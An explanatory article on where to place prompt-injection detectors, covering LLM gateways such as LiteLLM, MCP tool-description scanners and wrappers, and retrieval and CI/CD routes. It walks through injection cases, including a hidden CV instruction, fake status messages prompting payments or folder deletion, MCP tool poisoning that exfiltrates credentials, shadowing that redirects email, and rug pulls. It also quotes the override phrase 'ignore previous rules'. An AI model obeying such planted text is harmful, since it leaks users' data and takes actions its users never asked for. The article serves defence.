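# Where to screen for prompt injection: LLM gateways, MCP servers, retrieval pipelines and CI/CD

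## How text reaches a model and what a detector does with it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, a program that continues the text it is given. The attacker puts instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them instead of those of its user or the company that operates it. The name dates from 2022.

One common defence is a detector, a separate and usually much smaller program that reads text before the model does and flags likely injections. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), which compares fifteen such detectors, describes them as the easiest defence to deploy because they need no change to the model or the application around it. Companies usually put a detector in one of four places: the proxy through which their applications reach the model, the connection to outside tools, the search over stored documents,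 or the automated jobs that check and release code. The injections it can catch in each place depend on which text passes through and how the detector turns that text into a decision.

### One stream of text

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) gives the usual construction. A developer writes a prompt *p* that describes the task, the application attaches some data *d*, and the model computes F(*p* || *d*), where || denotes string concatenation. The model therefore receives one string, and anyone who can write part of *d* can put instructions in that string.

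Prompt injection looks like SQL injection, in which a visitor types a fragment of SQL, the language of database queries, into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the query so that the database never executes it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) argues that language models have no such separation. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, whatever their origin. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it for an interview, and the model may well do so.

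Applications use special tags to mark which parts of a prompt come from the operator, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give each its proper authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in the tags for each role and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activations. When they then put an entire conversation inside user tags, the classifier still scored passages in the style of the model's own reasoning as reasoning, at 85% on average, and almost not at all as user text. The style of the text outweighed its tag, which matters for prompt injection because attackers control the style of what they write.

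Researchers disagree about whether this can be fully repaired. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a preprint, offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible as long as instructions and data share one internal representation and nothing enforces a separation between them. The proof does not establish how rare successful attacks could become. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists research directions that might remove the proof's condition, such as blocks of data that the model cannot execute, or an external policy engine that decides which content may authorise an action. According to the survey, the delimiters, role labels and warnings already in use help, but they are not a hard security boundary.

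A detector has part of the same problem. "Please delete the project folder" is an ordinary instruction when the user types it and an injection when it arrives in a stranger's email. A detector that receives the text without its provenance (the record of who wrote it and how it arrived) can use only the wording to classify it.

### Direct and indirect injection

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, bases its main distinction on who the attacker is. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's primary user, who adds instructions to the more trusted ones from the application's designer. For example, a customer might tell a financial assistant that it is now in debug mode and should print recent card numbers. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, and the user is often the victim. The attacker plants instructions in a resource that the model will take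 in, such as a web page or a document, without interacting with the application.

OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in the software-security foundation's list of risks, points out that planted text doesn't have to be visible to people, as long as the model can parse it. An attacker can therefore use white letters on a white page. NIST describes two other ways to hide an injection. The attacker can encode the command, for instance in Base64, and ask the model to decode it, or can plant a harmless-looking pointer to a second resource that holds the real instructions. A detector that reads only the first resource will miss those instructions.

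### One request, step by step

The example here is a support assistant run by an online electronics retailer whose site also lists goods from outside sellers. Like the retailer's other applications, the assistant sends its requests through an LLM gateway, a proxy that forwards them to the model's API. It can search a store of documents, and it can look up orders and issue refunds through tools on a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. MCP is a standard that an application, called the host, uses to connect a model to tools. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a request to such a system into eight stages, and the sequence below is a simplified version. A customer wants to return a faulty router.

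1. The customer types her question. This is the first outside text, and the only place in the sequence where a direct injection can enter.
2. The host asks the MCP server which tools it offers. The server returns a tool description for each, a few sentences on what the tool does and when to use it, and the host puts them in the model's context. If another firm runs the server, another firm has now written part of the prompt.
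3. The application searches the document store for passages that bear on the question. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and the passages are chunks, the pieces into which the retailer split its documents for storage. Some come from its own manuals. Others come from a public forum where customers answer one another, so outside text enters here too, perhaps months after somebody posted it.
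4. The application joins the operator's instructions, the tool descriptions, the question and the chunks into one prompt and sends it through the gateway to the model. Nothing new enters.
5. The model replies with a request to look up the order, and the host passes the call to the MCP server.
6. The server returns the order record. This tool result contains a date, a price and the name of the product, which an outside seller typed into a listing form. The host adds the record to the context and sends the longer prompt through the gateway again. Steps 5 and 6 can repeat several times.
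7. The model writes its answer, and the application shows it to the customer.

Steps 2, 3 and 6 are open to indirect injection. Zhang and colleagues illustrate steps 3 and 6 with attacks that imitate routine status messages. In one, a page of product reviews contains hidden text that claims the user has authorised a tip to the page's creator and tells the agent to call the payment tool. In the other, a search of the user's mailbox returns a message claiming that the search failed and that deleting a folder will clear the cache.

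The retailer also uses a different model to review changes to its code repository. When somebody proposes a change, an automated job, part of continuous integration and delivery (CI/CD), gives it to this AI reviewer, which comments on it. Outside text can enter through the code, comments inside the code and the description of the change. *Type-Directed Privilege Separation* works through a similar case, in which an agent is told to read a bug report and fix the issues in it. Whoever files the bug report writes part of that agent's prompt. None of this text passes through the support assistant, and it reaches the gateway only if the developers route the reviewer's calls through it.

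### From text to decision

A detector reads a piece of text and returns a score, typically between 0 and 1. The operator sets a threshold, often 0.5, and treats any text that scores above it as an injection. The application can then block the request, remove the flagged text and continue, stop and ask a person, or let everything through and log it.

These choices have different consequences when the alarm is false. Suppose the seller's product name scores 0.8. If the host removes the tool result, the model never sees the order and cannot arrange the return. If the host stops to ask an employee, the customer waits. Liu counts both outcomes as a lost task, and counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of its tool results. Logging doesn't interrupt the customer's task. It can't stop an attack, but it leaves a record for reconstructing one afterwards, which is the main use Zhang and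 colleagues have in mind.

The simplest detectors are pattern rules, which search for phrases such as "ignore previous rules" or for marks that imitate the end of a data section, such as a row of hash signs or a closing tag. The model may treat the text after such a mark as a new instruction. Rules are fast, and a person can read them. They also work against some tricks that have a fixed signature. For example, attackers insert zero-width characters between letters to break up a forbidden word, so Zhang and colleagues suggest counting invisible characters and comparing the raw text with a standardised version. Rules do badly against plain rewording. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases for this reason, since an attacker can always phrase the same request another way.

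Small fine-tuned classifiers learn the patterns instead. A developer trains a compact language model on many texts labeled "injection" or "harmless" until its output separates the two. Fourteen of the fifteen detectors in Liu's comparison have between 68 million and 596 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which makes them small enough to run on every tool result. Most of them receive only the text, but Sheltron also takes markers that state the text's role and source.

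The third type is the prompted model, or judge, which is a general-purpose language model given a question about the text. Liu gave two judges the user's request and one tool result, and asked whether the result contained anything meant to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The prompt told them to answer "No" for ordinary requests between people. The score was the probability that the first word of the reply was "Yes", divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Because a judge can be given the user's request, it can compare the text with the task, which a classifier that sees only the text cannot do. A judge takes more compute to run (Liu's had seven and eight billion parameters), and it is itself a language model that takes the attacker's text as input. NIST cautions that prompted and fine-tuned detectors can themselves be attacked and may fail on the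 same inputs as the model they guard.

### What a detector can read at once

Every classifier has an input window, the longest text it can score in one pass. Ten of Liu's fifteen detectors have a window of 512 tokens, which is under 400 words of English, one has a window of 1,024, and four have a window of 2,048. A forum thread or a long order history easily exceeds 512 tokens, and then the detector either cuts the text off or scores it in pieces.

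Seven of the ten detectors with the short window cut off text after the 512th token, at least when run as their documentation describes, so the rest reaches the model unchecked. This matters because Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, found that malicious instructions worked better at the end of outside content than at the beginning or middle. They compared four models, all of them old by now.

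Meta's Prompt Guard detectors split long text into segments of 512 tokens instead, and Sheltron uses overlapping windows. In both cases, Liu took the highest score of any piece as the score of the whole. This covers the full text, but each score reflects only one piece, so an injection that sets up a false premise in one segment and makes its request in the next may look harmless in both. False alarms also add up. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, and the segments behave independently, a harmless document of twenty segments has an 18% chance of being flagged (1 − 0.99²⁰). Judges usually have far larger windows, but Liu still cut the tool results they received at 6,000 characters.

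### Counting errors

Suppose testers run a detector on 1,000 harmless tool results and 100 that contain injections. At the default threshold, it flags 200 of the harmless results and 90 of the injected ones. Its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless texts that it flags, is 20%, and it catches 90% of injections. The testers then raise the threshold until only 10 harmless results score above it, an FPR of 1%. If 60 of the injected results still score above the threshold, the detector's *detection at 1% FPR* is 60%.

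The second measure allows a fair comparison between detectors, since any of them can catch everything by flagging everything. Detection can fall steeply from one threshold to the other, as it did for one detector in Liu's tests, which went from catching 73% of injections to 2%. A low false positive rate matters because most live traffic is harmless. If the support assistant reads 10,000 harmless texts and 10 injected ones in a day, the detector in the example, at its stricter setting, raises 100 false alarms and 6 true ones. Published figures for detection at 1% FPR also tend to overstate performance slightly. Liu, for example, chose each threshold using the same harmless texts as the test, while an operator has to set it in advance.

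Those figures come from labelled text, much of it from three public benchmarks. AgentDojo, by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), gives an agent 97 tasks in a simulated office workspace, Slack, travel agency and bank. Its 629 security tests plant an attacker's instructions in the data that the tools return, though *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of task-and-attack pairs at more than 900. τ-bench, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), simulates customer service for a retailer (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks), with databases, tools and company policies. It contains no attacks, so Liu added some to product names, the same route as the outside seller's listing in the retailer's shop. BIPIA, by Yi and colleagues, inserts malicious instructions into emails, web pages, tables, articles to be summarised and answers about code.

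## The case for screening at the LLM gateway

The retailer's support assistant shares a gateway with its other applications, so an administrator can cover them all by putting one detector there. If every team had to add its own, the detectors would have different thresholds, and some teams would never add one. Security companies make checks for gateways. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, lists about fifty that a company can switch on. Most come from outside vendors, and not all are concerned with prompt injection.

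### One control for every application

LiteLLM gives applications one address and one request format, and passes each request to whichever model the operator has chosen. It supports about 140 providers, according to TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (2026). A detector at the gateway therefore stays in place when a team changes models, and it works in front of models that the company can reach only over the internet. Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, contrasts this with detectors that use a model's internal activations, which need access to the model itself and can't screen a text until the model has started to process it.

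Setting up the detector takes a few lines in a configuration file. According to LiteLLM's *Guardrails*, an administrator names the detector, chooses when it runs and sets `default_on` to true so that it runs on every request, even one that specifies no checks. With `default_on` off, which is the default, the detector runs only on requests that specify it or that come under a policy the administrator has set for a key, team or model.

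Screening at the gateway doesn't require changes to the application's code. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a screening proxy between a security tool and its model, and the tool only had to be given a new address. The gateway also keeps one log for all applications. If the retailer suspects an attack, its security team can search that log for the affected requests and the detector's verdicts instead of asking each team for its records.

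The gateway is also a good place to screen for indirect injection, because outside text ends up in a request that passes through it, whatever route the text takes into the support assistant. LiteLLM's *Adding Guardrail Support* advises developers to send the whole conversation to the detector in one call. A judge can then compare the customer's question with the order record. However, a whole conversation overflows a short input window far sooner than one tool result does.

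### What a chat request contains

Most gateways accept requests in OpenAI's chat format, which has a list of messages, each labelled with a role, and a separate list of tools the model may call. In the router example, the assistant's second request, sent after the order lookup, contains five kinds of content.

| Part of the request | Content in the router example | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| System message | Instructions to the assistant | The retailer |
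| User message | The customer's question, often with the retrieved chunks pasted in | The customer, the retailer's manual writers, forum members |
| Assistant message | The request to look up the order, with the order number | The model |
| Tool message | The order record, including the product name | The MCP server and the outside seller |
| Tool definitions | Names, descriptions and parameters of the order and refund tools | Whoever runs the MCP server |

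A gateway can read all five. LiteLLM also has a generic interface through which any vendor can connect a detector. According to LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API*, the detector receives the extracted texts, any images, the tool definitions, the tool calls and, for chat requests, the full list of messages with their roles. It also receives the caller's identity, such as the user and team the gateway key belongs to.

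According to API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, which documents a gateway called AISIX, agents resend the whole conversation with every request. If one old message triggers the detector, the gateway blocks every later request in the session, even though the model has already answered that message. AISIX therefore has a `latest_turn` setting that limits the check to the newest user message and tool results since the model's last reply. The gateway still forwards older messages to the model, so if the detector missed an injection the first time, the model keeps receiving it and the detector doesn't check it again.

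### Before, during and after the model call

In LiteLLM's `pre_call` mode, the gateway sends the request to the detector and waits for the verdict before sending anything to the model. Through the generic interface, the detector can let the request pass, block it, or return a rewritten version that the gateway sends instead.

If the detector blocks the request, the application typically receives HTTP error 400, the code for a bad request, with a message such as "Violated guardrail policy". The example custom checks in LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* instead return error 500, the code for a server fault. Client software often retries after a 500, which would send the same injection again. Installing the detector requires no new code, but handling its refusals well probably does. If the support assistant's developers haven't planned for a refusal, the customer may see only a generic failure message.

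Some integrations offer gentler responses. Cygnal, Gray Swan's detector, can have the gateway return a violation notice as if it were the model's reply, without an error code. LiteLLM's *Lakera AI* describes an advisory action for detectors that often raise false alarms. The gateway adds a system message telling the model that a detector flagged the user's latest message, perhaps wrongly, and that it should use its judgment. This avoids automatically blocking a legitimate user, but it leaves the decision to the model that the attacker is trying to influence.

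In `during_call` mode, LiteLLM sends the request to the detector and the model at the same time, and holds back the model's response until the verdict arrives. If the model takes two seconds and the detector half a second, the customer waits two and a half seconds under `pre_call` and two under `during_call`. However, the detector can no longer rewrite the request, because the model already has it. A block also doesn't cancel the model's work, so the company still pays for the undelivered response. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* recommends keeping this mode for logging.

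It also carries a security risk if the provider runs some of the model's tools on its own servers, because the model may have used them before the verdict arrives. The gateway can still keep the application from acting on an injected request, such as one for a refund, by holding back the model's response.

In `post_call` mode, the detector runs after the model has answered. For prompt injection, the most useful part of the answer to check is often a tool call. LiteLLM sends Cygnal the conversation, the tool definitions and the model's answer, so Cygnal can check whether a tool call follows from the user's request. If the seller's product name had led the model to request a refund the customer never mentioned, Cygnal could flag that call, and the gateway would return an error instead of passing it on. The retailer would also be sending its customers' questions and order records to Gray Swan.

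Not every detector gets this much context at the `post_call` stage. LiteLLM's generic interface supplies the messages and tool definitions only for request checks. For response checks, the detector has to judge the answer without that context, unless it saved the request and matches the two by their call identifier.

A fourth mode, `logging_only`, scans traffic in the background and never blocks it. By default, if the detector flags a request, LiteLLM doesn't scan the response, so the log shows an apparent attack but no scan result for the model's answer. An administrator can change this with one setting.

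Other gateways divide the work similarly. AISIX has input checks and output checks, returns error 422 for a blocked request on most routes, and offers a monitor mode that records what it would have blocked. TrueFoundry's *Bedrock Guardrails* describes a gateway that may run an input check alongside the model call but always finishes an output check before it releases the response.

### Which detectors read tool results

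A detector at the gateway catches an injection in the order record only if it reads tool messages. The documentation is often unclear about whether it does. LiteLLM's page on Cygnal and its *Pillar Security* page both describe `pre_call` as covering "User input only". If that is literally true, the seller's product name would go unchecked until the model had read it.

For Pillar, the label "user input" is probably loose wording, and may just mean the request as opposed to the response. Pillar connects through the generic interface, which supplies the full list of messages, and LiteLLM has a separate switch for leaving out tool results. But it's unclear from the documentation what Pillar does with the tool results it receives. For Cygnal, LiteLLM has a setting that sends only tool results, but explains it in connection with `post_call`.

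Lakera's coverage is better documented. LiteLLM tested the integration field by field on version 1.110.3, and for chat requests it lists only the text of user messages as screened. Two settings can keep system and tool messages from being sent to Lakera, which implies that they normally are sent, but LiteLLM's list of verified fields includes neither. In one test using OpenAI's newer Responses format, the instructions field alone contained text that should have been flagged, and the request reached the model.

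The documentation for other integrations specifies what they screen. LiteLLM's *Straiker* describes a detector that inspects tool definitions and tool calls and looks for injections hidden in tool output. Ovalix also receives tool calls and tool results, according to LiteLLM's catalogue, whereas Conduct evaluates "the user text". Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails even covers files attached to a tool result, according to LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails*.

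Gateways also differ in which content they check. AISIX checks all messages by default, including those from tools. In another gateway, agentgateway, request checks read the system prompt and ordinary message text, and only two types of check can be set to read tool call content, according to its *Bedrock Guardrails*. The safest course for an operator is to put a known injection in a tool result and see whether the detector flags it.

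### What is missing at the gateway

When the support assistant pastes forum posts into the user message, the gateway receives a single block of text labelled "user". The detector can't distinguish the customer's sentences from those copied from the forum. The identity that LiteLLM supplies doesn't help, because it identifies the person or application making the request, not the author of the forum post. Merging has one accidental benefit, which is that a detector that reads only user messages will also read the retrieved chunks.

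The system prompt creates a similar problem because, like an injection, it consists of instructions to the model. Since version 1.103.0, LiteLLM has scanned the main system prompt in requests that use Anthropic's format. LiteLLM warns that a strict filter may block requests from Claude Desktop even when the user's text is harmless, because this Anthropic application sends a long system prompt every time. LiteLLM offers a setting to skip the system prompt, which is reasonable if the operator wrote all of it. But some applications put retrieved documents in the system prompt, and the setting would let those documents through unscreened.

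Provider-run tools are a bigger gap. A developer can ask for a code interpreter or a search over stored files by adding a declaration to the request. LiteLLM passes that declaration to the detector, including details such as the file store's identifier. But the provider runs the search on its own servers and gives the results directly to its model. A check on the request can't cover those results because it runs before the search does.

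AISIX runs no checks on its file routes, so an uploaded document containing an injection passes through the gateway unchanged. The usage log doesn't show that the file went unscanned, because the fields for detector results are empty. AISIX also forwards encrypted reasoning, a record of the model's earlier thinking that only the provider can decrypt, without scanning it.

Finally, an application can go around the gateway. NeuralTrust's *LiteLLM*, a security vendor's guide to connecting its own detector, warns that the check doesn't cover requests sent straight to a provider, or the commands and MCP tools that an agent runs on a developer's machine. An operator can make direct requests harder by storing the provider keys only in the gateway, but a developer with a personal account can still send them.

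Even traffic that passes through the gateway may go unchecked. In AISIX, an administrator can attach a detector to one model and later place that model in a group that shares the load. Requests addressed to the group skip the detector, even when AISIX sends them to the protected model. Attaching the detector to the whole environment prevents this.

### How much delay a check adds

The delay depends mainly on the kind of detector. In Chen's comparison of published systems, compact models that classify a text in one pass take about 35 to 50 milliseconds, and larger models that generate their answer as text take about 200 to 600. Chen's own classifier, with 322 million parameters, averaged 22 milliseconds on a Huawei accelerator. These systems detect harmful content in general, but injection detectors of similar size should take roughly as long. Long conversations will take longer, and a detector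 run by an outside company adds network delay.

There is little reason to run a 40-millisecond check in parallel with the model, since few customers would notice the delay and `pre_call` keeps the injection from reaching the model. The case for `during_call` is stronger when the judge is slow. Agents increase the total delay because a sequential check slows every model call, and the support assistant makes at least two calls to handle one return.

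Streaming complicates checks on the response. Many applications display an answer as the model writes it. If the detector needs the whole answer, the gateway must either hold the text back until the check is done or release it before checking it. LiteLLM's ready-made checks that use its standard method hold it back by default. When a company writes its own `post_call` check, the check runs by default after the user has received the full answer, so it can log an attack but can't stop it. Developers who want to block a streamed answer have to write a different function that examines the text as it arrives.

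AISIX holds back either the full answer or one section at a time, depending on the detector. Where the buffer size is configurable, the default is 262,144 bytes, and AISIX blocks an answer that exceeds the buffer.

### The NeMo Guardrails proxy test

Koutidis and colleagues measured how well a screening proxy detected attacks and how much delay it added. They used NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's open-source toolkit for putting checks around a language model. They tested it on a model that reads security alerts and recommends responses, such as blocking an IP address. Attackers can write part of what this model reads, because logs record the contents of web requests and failed login attempts.

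The proxy made three calls to a language model for each request that passed. The first checked whether the log contained an instruction to the model rather than a description of a security event. The second performed the main task. The third checked the answer for personal data and details of the company's network. The calls ran one after another, and if the first found an injection, the proxy returned a refusal and made no further calls.

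The test set contained 200 attacks and 1,000 harmless log lines. Koutidis and colleagues made 150 of the attacks by embedding prompts from three public jailbreak benchmarks (collections of requests that a safe model should refuse) in realistic log entries. They made the other 50 by disguising such prompts, for instance with Base64 or invisible characters. The tests ran on one Apple M4 Max computer with a 14-billion-parameter model. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same classification prompt without the proxy.

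| Setup | Attacks caught | Harmless lines flagged | Median time | Model calls per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 25.0% | 0.0% | 0.31 s | 1 |
| NeMo Guardrails proxy | 94.5% | 0.1% | 14.14 s | 3 |
| Proxy with a pattern filter in front | 95.0% | 0.1% | 14.11 s | 2.88 |
| Small model decides what goes to the proxy | 58.0% | 0.0% | 0.18 s | 1.15 |

The proxy missed 11 attacks, ten of them from a single benchmark, HarmBench. Koutidis and colleagues attribute those ten misses to requests that the first check judged ambiguous. Nobody tuned the check to the test set, which makes the result more credible. The choice of attacks weakens it, because most ask for something harmful, and a model can recognise that without being able to detect prompt injection. An injected request to refund an order contains nothing harmful in itself. The false-positive rate also rests on one flagged line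 in 1,000, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. Those lines came from system logs, which are more uniform than customer emails, so the rate may not hold for email.

The rise from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds starts from a very fast baseline, because the model usually answered the classification question with a bare "NO". An application that already waits several seconds for a written answer wouldn't become 46 times slower. The number of calls is a better guide because it doesn't depend on the hardware. Blocked requests took about half a second, so nearly all the delay fell on harmless traffic. Koutidis and colleagues consider the delay acceptable where a person reviews each recommendation, but prohibitive for immediate decisions such as whether to allow a login.

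Koutidis and colleagues also tried to save time by having a small model of three billion parameters read each request first and pass on only those it flagged as suspicious (last row of the table). The median time fell below that of the model alone, but the small model let many attacks through without further checks. When the proxy also rechecked the requests the small model had classified as harmless, it again caught 95.0% of attacks but needed 3.64 calls per request, more than the proxy by itself. They suggest merging the checks into a single faster one instead.

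### When the detector does not answer

When a detector crashes, times out or returns something unusable, the gateway must either let the request through (failing open) or refuse it (failing closed). A gateway that fails closed turns a detector fault into an outage for every application behind it. If it fails open, the applications keep working without protection, and an attacker who can overload the detector can get past it.

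The defaults differ even within LiteLLM. The generic interface and Straiker both fail closed. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* lists the same default for Palo Alto Networks' detector, with a ten-second timeout. Cygnal fails open after up to 30 seconds. AISIX used to fail open when its configuration file didn't specify a behavior, but version 0.11.0 changed that default to fail closed. An operator who upgrades without noticing the change could find that a detector failure now blocks requests that used to pass.

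Each retry through the generic interface gets the full timeout again, so a check with a five-second timeout and one retry can hold a request for ten seconds before it fails. With five retries, the most LiteLLM allows, the same check can hold a request for 30 seconds.

For Straiker, LiteLLM recommends failing closed before the model call and open after it, so that an outage doesn't withhold an answer the model has already produced. This makes sense for a chatbot that only writes text, but an agent's "answer" may be a request to issue a refund, which failing open would release unchecked. The retailer would do better to fail closed at both points for any application that can spend money or change records.

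### Attacks on the gateway itself

Gateways attract attackers because they store the keys to every model provider a company uses and often log prompts and responses. In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP published malicious versions of LiteLLM on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that Hudson Rock later analysed 153 gigabytes of data stolen in a LiteLLM supply-chain attack that month and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains.

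In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting a flaw in LiteLLM. Two functions for testing a connection to an MCP server accepted a command and ran it on the gateway's machine. Anyone with a valid gateway key, however limited, could use them. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026), researchers found that a second flaw, in a web framework that LiteLLM uses, removed the need for a key.

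On 13 October, the security company Check Point published two more flaws. One let any user of the gateway change its configuration and potentially take it over. The other let a user redirect the gateway's outgoing requests, and the provider keys in them, to another server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities* reports that version 1.83.9 fixes both. An attacker who controlled the configuration could also switch off the detector for every application.

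These are familiar software faults that the detector didn't cause. A company that already runs a gateway adds little to this risk by attaching a detector, but one that installs a gateway only to screen for prompt injection would have a new store of keys and conversations to defend.

The log is part of that risk. On 21 October, attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM, which stayed on PyPI for less than two hours. LiteLLM believes they first broke into the company's internal gateway, which was reachable from the public internet, and found its engineers' GitHub access tokens in the logs. The company had seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sometimes include such tokens in response bodies, and a gateway that logs response bodies may record them. An operator who wants to use the log as evidence of attacks therefore has to remove credentials from it and restrict who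 can read it.

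## The case for checking MCP tool descriptions before the model reads them

A detector at the gateway can read tool descriptions, but it receives them again with every request, mixed with the rest of the prompt. The host gets them earlier and separately, when it connects to an MCP server. At that point there is little text to check, the model hasn't read any of it, and a person can still refuse the tool. This matters most for servers that other firms run, such as a parcel company's server that the retailer might connect to its support assistant so that customers can track deliveries.

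### The tools/list exchange

After connecting, the host sends the server a `tools/list` request. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description and an input schema, which lists the tool's parameters and can describe each one in words. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) points out that MCP sets no limit on the length or content of a description. A server can also supply general instructions for using it.

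*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) explains that the host combines the tools from all connected servers into one list. The model reads every description in the list to choose a tool, so a description can influence the model even if it never picks that tool.

*Jumping the line*, by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrates an attack that uses a tool description to falsely claim that the user's computer runs an unusual operating system on which every command needs a certain prefix. The prefix is itself a command that opens the user's home directory to everyone on the machine. Claude Desktop and the other applications in the test added it to commands that they ran through other tools. MCP expects a host to get the user's consent before it calls a tool, but this attack works without any call to the malicious tool.

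### Poisoning, shadowing and rug pulls

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the name "tool poisoning" for malicious instructions in a tool description. In its example, the description of a tool that adds two numbers also contains instructions to read files that hold the user's credentials and pass their contents to the tool in an extra parameter. Cursor, a programming application with a built-in agent, followed these instructions in Invariant Labs' test. Its approval dialog didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see that it contained a stolen key.

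In shadowing, a tool's description changes how the model uses another server's tool. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and to a malicious one that offered only a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description claimed that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a certain address. Cursor then sent the user's messages to the attacker, even when the user had specified a different recipient. The parcel company's server could similarly redirect refunds by making a false statement about how the refund tool works. The log would show only a call to the retailer's own tool.

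Li and Gao tested shadowing five times on each combination of host and model. On Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, they used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and shadowing worked in most settings. Claude Desktop, which they tested only with Claude Sonnet 4, sometimes blocked the call and sometimes displayed a refusal but made the call anyway.

A rug pull is a change to a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. Schneider explains in *Why MCP security is different* that this doesn't require a software update, because the server can return different text the next time a host sends `tools/list`. He cites an Elastic Security Labs finding that most hosts don't ask for approval again. Servers on the user's own machine can also change through updates. Li and Gao note that `npx`, a common command for starting servers, fetches the newest version every time if the user adds the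 `latest` tag.

The attacker may not be the original developer. Li and Gao found 212 listings in public registries whose owners had deleted their GitHub accounts, so anyone could register the same account name and publish a replacement server. Another 304 were open to a similar takeover because the owner had changed account names. Poisoned descriptions seem to have been rare when Li and Gao collected their data in mid-2025. Using their own scanner, they found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions in four registries with 52,539 listings, though a scanner can miss carefully worded attacks.

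### Scanning the configuration

Invariant Labs built mcp-scan to find such descriptions. It locates the files where applications such as Claude Desktop and Cursor list their MCP servers, connects to each server and checks the descriptions it returns. According to Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference*, mcp-scan reports an error when a description contains an injection, refers to a tool on another server, or gives the agent instructions that interfere with its course of action. Suspicious words such as "important" produce only a warning.

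Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* describes tool pinning, a feature for detecting rug pulls. The scanner stores a hash of each tool description, a short code computed from the text that changes if even one character does. At the next scan, it recomputes the hash and warns of a possible rug pull if the two don't match.

Rubinlake's *Agent Scan Assess* notes that the mcp-scan package now installs Snyk's Agent Scan. Snyk describes a scan that ends in a report for the user to review, and a background mode that scans at regular intervals and reports to a security team. Snyk's introduction to the product doesn't mention tool pinning or the live proxy that PyPI listed for an older version of mcp-scan.

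Scanning a local server is itself risky because Agent Scan has to start the server to get its descriptions, which runs the server's code on the user's machine. Agent Scan shows the command and asks for consent first, except in automated build jobs, where nobody can answer and the operator has to turn off the consent request. Snyk recommends using a sandbox for untrusted servers. Scanning also sends the tool names and descriptions to Snyk for analysis.

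### A wrapper that checks every message

Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) argues that a configuration scanner may catch a malicious first version but will miss an injection that arrives in a later update. Users can install and update servers through any package manager, so it would be hard to force a scan each time. Trail of Bits also argues that public registries offer little protection because they have no common standard for reviewing what they list. It recommends putting the check at the boundary between the server and the model's context.

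Its own tool, mcp-context-protector, is a wrapper program that passes messages between the host and one server. When the user first adds a server, the wrapper blocks all its tools and withholds their descriptions from the host. The user reads the descriptions in a separate program, optionally with a detector's results, and approves them. The wrapper saves the approved version and compares it with what the server sends later. It hides any new or altered tool until the user approves it, and blocks the whole server if the server's general instructions change. It can also make visible the control characters that attackers use to hide text from people reading in a terminal.

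With this design, a changed description can't reach the model without somebody's approval, however well the attacker disguises the injection, because the wrapper reacts to the change and doesn't need to recognise the attack. A daily scanner that stores hashes would notice the same change, but possibly after the model had read the new text. A scanner also makes its own connection to the server, so a malicious server might send it a harmless version, whereas the wrapper checks the copy meant for the host.

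The wrapper communicates through MCP, so it works with existing hosts and servers. Trail of Bits contrasts it with the Extended Tool Definition Interface, a proposed revision of MCP that uses signatures to establish where a tool definition came from and whether it has changed. The revision would require host and server developers to change how they work and to manage cryptographic keys.

The wrapper's main drawback is the reviewing it requires. A vendor with a large API may update its descriptions whenever the API changes, and Trail of Bits expects users who face frequent approvals to start missing signs of malice or to stop using the wrapper. It recommends that security engineers centrally review servers that change often. The wrapper also has no access to the conversation, so it can't check whether a tool call fits what the user asked for.

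mbgsec's *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), a response to the announcement, raises two practical objections. Developers have to set up their servers through the wrapper, and therefore can't use the tool stores that the makers of Claude, ChatGPT and Cursor are building. It is also hardly feasible to chain several MCP gateways, so most developers will have only one. They will probably prefer a general gateway with logging, caching and some security features to one that offers only security.

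Airia sells a gateway of this more general kind. According to Airia, the gateway scans tool names and descriptions when an administrator selects tools, but the administrator can still add a flagged tool. The gateway then answers `tools/list` from its own saved list, so if the server changes a description, the model keeps reading the approved one and nobody has to respond to an alert. However, the saved description may be out of date if the tool itself has changed.

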